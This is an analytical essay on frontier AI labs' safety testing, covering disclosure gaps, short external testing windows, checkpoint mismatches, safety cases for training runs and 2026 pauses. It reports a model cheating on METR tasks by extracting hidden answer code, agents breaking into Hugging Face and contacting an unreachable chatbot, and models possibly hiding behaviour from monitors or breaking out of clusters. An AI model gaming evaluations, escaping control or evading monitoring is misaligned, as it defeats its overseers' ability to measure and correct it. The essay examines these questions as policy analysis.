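OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its strongest models, but a comparison with GPT-4o, the model customers might switch from, would have been more useful. OpenAI had assessed GPT-4o and found it to be below its danger thresholds, and it was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable. Kahn and Nolan noted that, without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 was also below those thresholds. OpenAI could have answered that question in a page by comparing the two models on the same dangerous-capability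 tests.

OpenAI's "Pro" models raise the question of what counts as a separate model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that the system card published with GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more expensive Pro version. They estimated that its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had no card of its own, was for about two months the best available model for some biology tasks with both helpful and dangerous uses.

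They later corrected part of their argument. OpenAI had released Pro versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. A Pro version is probably the same underlying model but uses more computing power on each question, for example to produce several answers and choose the best. A commenter suggested that OpenAI considers such a system safe if the underlying model is safe.

That makes the missing card less alarming, but OpenAI hasn't always relied on this reasoning. In 2025 it tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because extra computing could raise the scores and the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had also tested the Pro version of GPT-5.4 and kept the results private.

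Meta was more cautious with a similar product, Muse Spark Contemplating, in which several copies of a model work on a question together. It wrote a separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 3 June 2026, for which it repeated only the tests that extra reasoning seemed likely to affect. The score on a test of laboratory protocols rose from 87.3 to 93.7, while that on a molecular biology test fell from 54.4 to 52.0. Meta left the model in the same risk categories. The assumption that extra computing would make no important difference therefore seems to have held here, and Meta could check it without repeating every test.

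Google's 2025 plan to publish a full report "once per model family" leaves a wider gap in reporting. Bankston worried that Google would stop reporting separately on versions trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave quite differently from the original, and people would especially want new tests of one trained for cybersecurity.

Developers also update models without changing their names. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what nine AI providers disclose after release, quotes Google's notice that one kind of model name "always points to the latest stable model". A company using such a name could read the model's card on launch day and be using a different version a few months later without changing anything. Even if Google published the card on the day of release, that doesn't show when, or whether, it reported on the later version.

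### 857 releases in China

The largest count of safety reports by release date covers Chinese companies. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express gives the main results:

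| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information that did not meet the firm's definition. Even among the 31 models with a result, 22 did not have it by launch.

A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a subject such as harmful output, resistance to attempts to bypass its rules, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the result could be a number or a substantive conclusion. A general statement that the company had evaluated a model did not count, nor did a result for the main model in a family when researchers were considering another size or version.

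DeepSeek is an example of the first exclusion. In a general document about its models, the company says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that when the company released v3.2 in December 2025, the system card mentioned no such tests. DeepSeek may have run them without publishing the results. It had also published the model's weights, so it could not have withdrawn the model in response to a report published after launch.

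Baptista makes clear in a Reuters report, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, that SemiAnalysis measured whether developers published test results, not whether they ran tests. Chinese officials may have seen test results for some of the 813 models during the security assessments that many services need before launch, though these assessments focus mainly on a service's answers.

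The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis included 741 models intended for products and 116 research models. Leaving out the research models would raise the share to at most 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models. Grouping the models into families could change the share much more. If the average family had ten members, there would be about 86 families. The share of families with at least one result would be 36% if the 31 results came from 31 different families, but less than 5% if they all came from four. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide their models differently.

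The figure is also lower because the count starts in 2021. Fewer people expected a safety report with each model then, two years before the White House pledges. A percentage for 2026 alone would better reflect current practice.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so we can't tell from its 3.6% how far the Chinese companies are behind them. *Silent Updates* found that seven of its nine providers (78%), which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, publish safety measurements. This is a share of companies, and a company counts even if many of its models have no report.

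OpenAI's releases in mid-April 2025 show how much the result can depend on what is counted. Within three days, the company released three sizes of GPT-4.1, as well as o3 and o4-mini. Only o3 and o4-mini, which launched together, had a system card at launch. That is 40% of the five models, or 50% of the two launches. If GPT-4.1 is excluded because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model, the figure is 100%.

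This problem doesn't affect SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Meta's report on Muse Spark covers all three, whatever day it came out. The Chinese total is zero whether one counts every minor version or only the most capable models.

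## Is testing finished before the release date is fixed?

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o before the company's safety team had begun its final tests, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. Staff had already received invitations to a launch party. GPT-4o was the first big test of the five-month-old Preparedness Framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

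One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the team was rethinking its whole approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

In April, OpenAI's preparedness team realised that time for testing would be short and agreed on a fallback with company leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The results could therefore still have changed which model customers got, even if the launch date stayed the same. This was a sensible plan because it made a bad result much easier to act on. But it worked only if a week was long enough to find the problem, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have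 little time to study the results.

Some outside work on GPT-4o continued after its launch on 13 May. Outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June, and METR published its own report on 7 August, 86 days after the launch.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that eight people who worked for the company or tested its models said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person familiar with that work said some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A one-week test would have missed them unless the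 testers had known from the start what to look for.

Outside testers' access varied over time rather than declining steadily from months to days. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their releases in 2023, but then seems to have had no special access for about a year, which the blog AI Lab Watch complained about in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR reported having three weeks to test o3, the model OpenAI was about to release when the Financial Times published its story.

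OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

More computers make some tests faster. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes one. Before release, OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the answers that broke OpenAI's rules. A test like this is also a good way to find out whether a new model is worse than the last one at something OpenAI already measures.

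After the tests are run, someone still has to interpret the results. In a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers about hate fell from 94.3% with the previous model to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A team with only a day left before launch might dismiss a real problem as a similar false alarm.

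Automation helps least when the test measures what people do. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Anthropic ran one to study how much Claude Opus 4 helps people acquire biological weapons. Hiring twice as many participants makes the result more precise, but doesn't shorten the time each of them needs. OpenAI has also asked biologists to try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and judge how much it would help a novice (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Software could imitate the novice, but the developer would then need evidence that it behaves like a real one.

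Another slow method is to train a model on dangerous material and see how capable it becomes, which takes custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Heidecke's reply doesn't answer this criticism, because a faster version of another test doesn't replace this one, which OpenAI didn't run on its newer models.

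### How long outside testers had

Outside testers' access is easier to document than developers' own testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures on this access with an AI's help and spot-checked them. The table shows most of the figures for 2025 and 2026. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and US CAISI is its American counterpart. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

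| Model | Released | Tester | Time before release | Version tested, if stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of testing | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | At most 7 days | Early snapshot |
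| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints |
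| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

Many developers don't publish these figures, so the table may not be typical. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch.

Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 20 working days before the release, but sent OpenAI preliminary results after 16. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's recommended minimum.

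According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests, but seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

A pass is weaker evidence of safety when testers have had less time. Suppose 5% of new models have a particular dangerous ability, and testers would find it 90% of the time with a month but only half the time with a week. A model that passes would still have about a 0.5% chance of having the ability after the month-long test, and 2.6% after the one-week test. The short test is still useful, but it leaves about five times as much risk. A system card that said only that outside experts had found no problem would not show how long they had to look.

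### What they could not conclude

According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" to develop. Apollo had received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

Test results can be inconclusive for reasons other than a lack of time. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and the higher figure was far beyond what METR's tasks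 can reliably measure. METR considered neither figure robust.

METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. That may well be right, but METR was judging whether the model was likely to be exceptional after the direct measurement had failed. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitoring, and said that testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

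Most outside testers have not had that access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that they have worked with checkpoints through an API, which lets them send questions and receive answers. They can also ask the developer for more information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI answered a checklist of METR's questions for GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse.

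A longer study can reach a stronger conclusion but may finish after the launch. In November 2026 METR finished a months-long investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. The two estimates are compatible, but Ajeya Cotra of METR read the new report as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which triggers its remaining promises to delay. METR's team had deep access for this work, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access much like that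 of Anthropic's own risk staff.

### Which version did they test?

Developers often keep training a model while people test it. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, instead of the final model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. Whether they were close enough for the test results to apply depends on what changed. A week of training on laboratory problems could affect a model's knowledge of viruses, though a week of training it to be more polite probably wouldn't.

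OpenAI's system card for o1 caused a dispute about this in December 2024. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi objected that the card's results did not come from the version that customers received.

Some developers have since done better, at least in their own tests. One edition of the Future of Life Institute's index records that the final safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6 used the released version. It doesn't record this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Evaluations of the released version are not necessarily thorough, however. For Z.ai's GLM-4.6, the index lists none for cyberattacks, automated AI research or deception.

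External testers may get an older version of a model even when the developer tests the final one. Anthropic ran its final tests on the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gave UK AISI an early snapshot a week before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a lot during a 20-day evaluation, so testers who start early have more time but may end up describing a different model from the one released. Developers can give them the early version first and then the final one for a shorter check.

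The product can also differ from the tested model because of its settings. OpenAI published the highest scores Astra achieved at any effort level, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) notes that these may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. Reporting the highest score is cautious for a test of dangerous abilities, but it would be misleading for a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests.

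### What a fixed date does to a finding

When a company fixes a launch date early, testers get only the time left after training. A plan might allow six weeks for testing, but if training runs three weeks late, testers have only three weeks unless the company moves the launch.

Some findings are easy to address on a schedule like this, because staff can tighten a filter, restrict access or rewrite a paragraph of the system card in a few days. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work and still launched on time. But if a problem requires more training and a new round of tests, fixing it could take weeks. A safety team that knows how expensive a delay would be may then look for the best fix that fits the time available.

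Uncertain findings are even easier to override. An inconclusive result delays the launch if testers must first show that the model is safe enough, but not if the launch will go ahead unless they find something alarming. A company can switch from the first rule to the second by announcing a release date, without changing its safety framework. After that, the tests mostly serve to approve a launch that has already been decided, even if the testers do excellent work.

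Outside testers have little power to force a delay. OpenAI's standard contract terms require them to get written approval before publishing anything, and class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester who finds a problem before launch can therefore warn the company, but needs its approval to warn the public. METR says it understood OpenAI's review of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol to be a check for confidential material, and that the review didn't change the report's conclusions. It also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

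Outsiders seem to have more effect if they are involved while the developer is still designing its tests. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR and others to review its experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The review took several weeks. METR (2025) reports making 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted five of the six most urgent and three of the other 11. OpenAI gave reasons for those it turned down.

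METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. The review covered versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. METR published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release, so it could improve the report and inform decisions about later models but couldn't affect the launch.

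A staged release gives testers more time. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a limited group, and used that period to strengthen its safeguards with outside experts before the general release. It called this its most extensive evaluation period yet. A preview helps only if it is small enough that a dangerous model would do little damage, and if the wider release can still be delayed.

### Fitting a six-week study into four weeks

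Suppose a developer expects its last checkpoint on 1 March 2027 and has fixed the launch for 29 March. It wants to measure how much the model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, which takes a six-week study with human participants. If the study starts when the last checkpoint is ready, the results will arrive two weeks after the launch.

The developer can start the study earlier with an unfinished version. The developer needs the results by 22 March to leave a week for the internal report and the decision, so the study has to begin by 8 February.

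| Date | Study on the last checkpoint | Study on an earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | – | Study begins |
| 1 March | Last checkpoint ready; study begins | Last checkpoint ready; automated tests compare it with the earlier one |
| 22 March | Study half finished | Results arrive; staff assess what has changed since February |
| 29 March | Launch | Launch |
| 12 April | Results arrive | – |

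The early study tested the February model, so the developer needs an argument that connects the results to the March version it will release. Suppose novices using the February version completed 25% of the steps, and the developer had decided beforehand to add stronger safeguards if that figure passed 30%. With earlier models, each 10-point rise on an automated biology test came with a rise of about 5 points in the human study. If the March version scores 2 points higher on the automated test, the developer can estimate that novices would complete about 26% of the steps. If it scores 15 points higher, the estimate is 32.5%, which is above the 30% threshold.

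This argument depends on the link between the two tests, which a developer may have to estimate from just two or three earlier models. The link could also fail to hold if the last three weeks of training taught the model to coach beginners patiently, since a multiple-choice biology test might not detect that. The developer should therefore decide before 8 February how large a change would make the early study unusable. If the change is larger, the developer can repeat the study and delay the launch, or keep the date and add safeguards as if the model had crossed the limit, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

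## Is anything assessed before training or internal use begins?

Before pre-training, the model doesn't exist yet, so an assessment has to rely on the data, the computers, the plan for the run and older or smaller models. A reinforcement learning (RL) run is easier to assess because it starts from a pre-trained model. By internal deployment, the model is nearly finished, and staff can run most of the tests they would run before a release. Most of the new rules that developers announced in 2026 concern RL runs and internal use, and developers have promised much less about pre-training.

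### What staff can know in advance

Developers can forecast some properties of a large model from small ones, because a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the computing used to train it increases. Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computing of the one before, and their avoidable errors are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32. Each step cuts the error by a fifth, so the developer can expect an error of about 0.26 from a model trained with ten times the computing of the third. OpenAI made a forecast like this for GPT-4, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing, and reported in 2023 that the forecast had been accurate.

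But staff can't tell from a forecast of how well a model will predict text whether it will be able to hack into a bank. They have to guess from what earlier models could do. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face even though that model already existed, and guessing about a future one is harder.

Before an RL run, staff can test the checkpoint from which it will start. The results are much better evidence than a forecast, but the run may change the behaviour they tested. A model that was honest at the start can learn that cheating earns reward, so the tests have to continue during the run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting the misbehaviour that the company's monitors flag at each step of training, and using the counts to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

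Staff can also assess the computers the model will train on, and the security around them, before the run starts. The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own training environments and look for gaps. This method is limited because the attacker is an existing model, and the next one will probably be better at attacking. Security against human thieves is easier to assess early, because their methods depend less on how the training turns out.

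Finally, a developer can decide in advance which warnings will halt the run and who has to act on them.

### A safety case for one training run

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of a claim, the scope within which the claim should hold, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

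Suppose a developer wants to train a coding model with RL for 30 days. Its main claim is that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company's research computers. The scope is one starting checkpoint, one set of tasks, one cluster of computers and 30 days. If the team later wants to add tasks that use the internet, or let other staff use the model, it has to write a new case. The team breaks the main claim into three smaller ones:

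| Claim | Evidence from before the run | Team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try to break out | Tests of the starting checkpoint; records of a smaller run | 10% chance of a serious attempt |
| An attempt would probably fail | Two weeks of attacks on the cluster by the developer's best existing model | 5% chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Staff would stop a successful attempt before it did harm | A drill in which monitors caught 192 of 200 staged break-outs | 4% chance of missing it |

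If the estimates are independent, the chance of harm is 10% × 5% × 4%, or 1 in 5,000. But a model clever enough to break out may also be good at hiding it, and the staged break-outs in the drill may have been easy to spot. If monitors would miss half of the real ones, the chance of harm rises to 1 in 400. The test results are the same in both calculations, and only the argument about how the failures are related differs.

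The developer also has to decide how much risk to accept. If its limit is 1 in 1,000, the run can start only if the team is right that the failures are independent. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines could help here, because the people who want to start a run are the least likely to question an assumption that lets them do it.

The estimates also help set the stopping conditions. If the model makes a serious attempt to break out in the first week, the 10% estimate was probably too low, and the case no longer supports the remaining three weeks.

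Some of the claims that matter most are hard to support before a run. Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company for four months, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will examine. They concern subversion, which means that a model secretly works against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
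- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI says the outside assessments will complement its safety cases. But nobody can check what training rewarded until training has begun, or what a model did in internal use until staff have used it. Evidence from those checks can support a decision to continue a run or release a model. A case for starting a run has to rely on predictions or on what happened with an earlier model.

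### What AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that researchers who write about AI safety cases mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. In other dangerous industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. A developer who starts an AI safety case after training considers the model safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it.

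They would like the case to cover earlier choices, such as whether to change the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, or whether to build a new design despite the risk that its reasoning would be harder to follow. They also object to writing separate cases for stages such as pre-training, because a decision at one stage affects the others. OpenAI's September guidelines have this limitation, since they cover only RL training and leave out internal and external deployment.

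Another fault they found is a missing argument. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. The coding-model example shows that a gap in the argument can hide a risk more than ten times larger.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand why a stronger fan blade survives a collision with a bird, while nobody can calculate how a model will behave from the data and methods used to train it. AI developers therefore have to depend more on testing, which comes late in development. They could still write down before training which dangers they expect and why they chose a particular design.

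Some critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. Greenblatt thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk during development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everybody already believes.

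### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people working on the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the case as paperwork. BAE presented its work as finished while about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Neither the ministry's project team nor its adviser, QinetiQ, challenged this properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

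The Nimrod safety case was late by the standards of Feakins and colleagues, since the aircraft had been in service for decades. It could still have been useful, because the ministry could have modified the aircraft or stopped refuelling it in the air. The safety case failed because its writers expected to find that the aircraft was safe. A developer could make the same mistake in a safety case written months before a training run, if its last five models caused no disaster and its staff expect the same of the sixth. The staff would have less excuse than the people who trusted the Nimrod, because the aircraft stayed much the same from year to year, while each new model can do things the last one couldn't. OpenAI accepts that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

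Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry and others considered and rejected this idea. OpenAI's dissent report is another way to address the problem, and probably a better one than renaming, because it gives somebody the job of finding flaws in the argument.

### Reviews and pauses in 2026

According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of the model for signs of bad behaviour before giving most staff access. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage its internal systems, and said it had never done this kind of check before.

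A one-day review can find common problems but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. If reviewers watch it do 3,000 tasks in a day, they have a 26% chance of seeing the problem. If 2,000 employees then each give the model ten tasks a day, the problem will occur about twice a day. The company would therefore probably discover it through internal use, which the review was supposed to make safe. A short review is still worth doing, because a problem that occurs once in 100 tasks would almost certainly appear, and staff could fix it before the model had access to anything important.

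OpenAI's two-week pause in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, came when RL training was already under way. Help Net Security reports that the company also stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume.

OpenAI's decision about its largest planned RL run was closer to a real assessment in advance. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI held the run back while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, then restarted it on 28 August. The restart came ten days after OpenAI announced the hold. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI gathering evidence before letting a large run proceed. But OpenAI probably would not have waited without the break-in, and it does not seem to have published which results would have kept the run on hold.

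For Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that had to take place before "broader internal deployment". This requirement applied to widening access, so it may not have covered the first employees who used the model.

The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It then resumed training with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

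The incident also tested OpenAI's August stopping rule, which gave staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitors noticed the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. They may have thought at first that the alert was false or that the breach wasn't serious enough for the rule to apply, or they may have missed the deadline. The published times don't show which, but a clearly written stopping condition isn't enough to make people act on it quickly.

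Eight days into this pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for RL training while still working on a framework to make them standard practice. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by 9 November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

That is a quick change for something OpenAI had called an aspiration six weeks earlier. It may also be a smaller change than it seems. A company with thousands of research jobs is unlikely to write a long argument for each one, so a single safety case may cover many jobs, or "safety case" may now mean a short form. Outsiders can't judge, because OpenAI has not published the safety cases, the dissent reports, or any record of how often senior leaders have refused approval.

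The November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, added a safety review of both the model and its safeguards between stages. The Japanese report describes what happens before each move:

| Move | Assessment beforehand |
|---|---|
| From research to internal deployment | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it, including replays of past coding work at OpenAI |
| From internal to external deployment | More alignment and safety tests; outside testing of the most capable models; a second look at alerts from internal use |

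OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. It also says the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, which leaves OpenAI free to move a model forward without the group's involvement.

Training belongs to the research stage, so a model can complete its training before the first of these reviews. The safety case is the only assessment that could prevent a training run from starting. OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow its releases, according to IT之家. Slower releases would suggest that the process has some effect, but nobody outside the company can compare the delay with the findings unless the cases are public.

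ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let METR, an outside organization, assess alignment and monitoring in its largest RL run. If this is the run that restarted on 28 August, the agreement came 80 days into it, too late for METR's findings to affect the decision to start. They could still affect whether OpenAI continues the run or how it uses the model.

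### Anthropic postpones pre-training

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees would move from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

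Some press coverage conflated this with a separate pause on releases. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) mentions only a release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports two decisions, one on the general release of new advanced models and one on when to begin training the next model.

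The training delay is unusual because it came before the run, so Anthropic can deal with weak security before it has spent the money that would make stopping harder to justify. Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't seem to mind the delay.

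Amodei said that the delay was not a response to a security incident, or to a credible worry about one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as proactive. That sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses:

| Decision | When it took effect | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reviews Mythos Preview | Before wide internal use | Concern about what the model might do | 24 hours |
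| OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models | During training | An incident, and early evidence about Astra | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest RL run | Before the run | The same incident and evidence | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | During training and testing | An incident | 11 days |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training | Before the run | No incident, according to Amodei | At least 6 weeks |

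Anthropic's decision to delay the run may not have come from a planned assessment, even though no incident prompted it. Anthropic might have carried out a formal review in October and found its security inadequate for the new model, or its executives might simply have wanted more time. Part of the delay might also have happened anyway because chips arrived late. No public source identifies either a document that led to the decision or the standard that Anthropic has to meet by January. The Mythos Preview review is the strongest candidate for a planned assessment, but it doesn't seem to have affected whether staff got the model.

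Amodei also announced that, after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it internally for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that the wait is experimental and that Amodei considers it a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors.

The wait would give staff time to test the model before it helps build the next one. It's much longer than the 24 hours that Mythos Preview got, but it contains only ten working days, half of what the European Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. As press reports describe it, the rule sets how long Anthropic has to wait but doesn't require it to find out anything in particular. If testers were still investigating a worrying result on day 14, the rule would not stop researchers from starting to use the model. Anthropic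 could fix this by ending the wait only when a named person approves the test results, and no earlier than day 14.

Its effect on speed would also be modest. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every 90 days and needed each one to build the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller.

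### Deciding the limits before the next model

All of these decisions concern a single developer, which has to worry that its rivals won't wait. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews.

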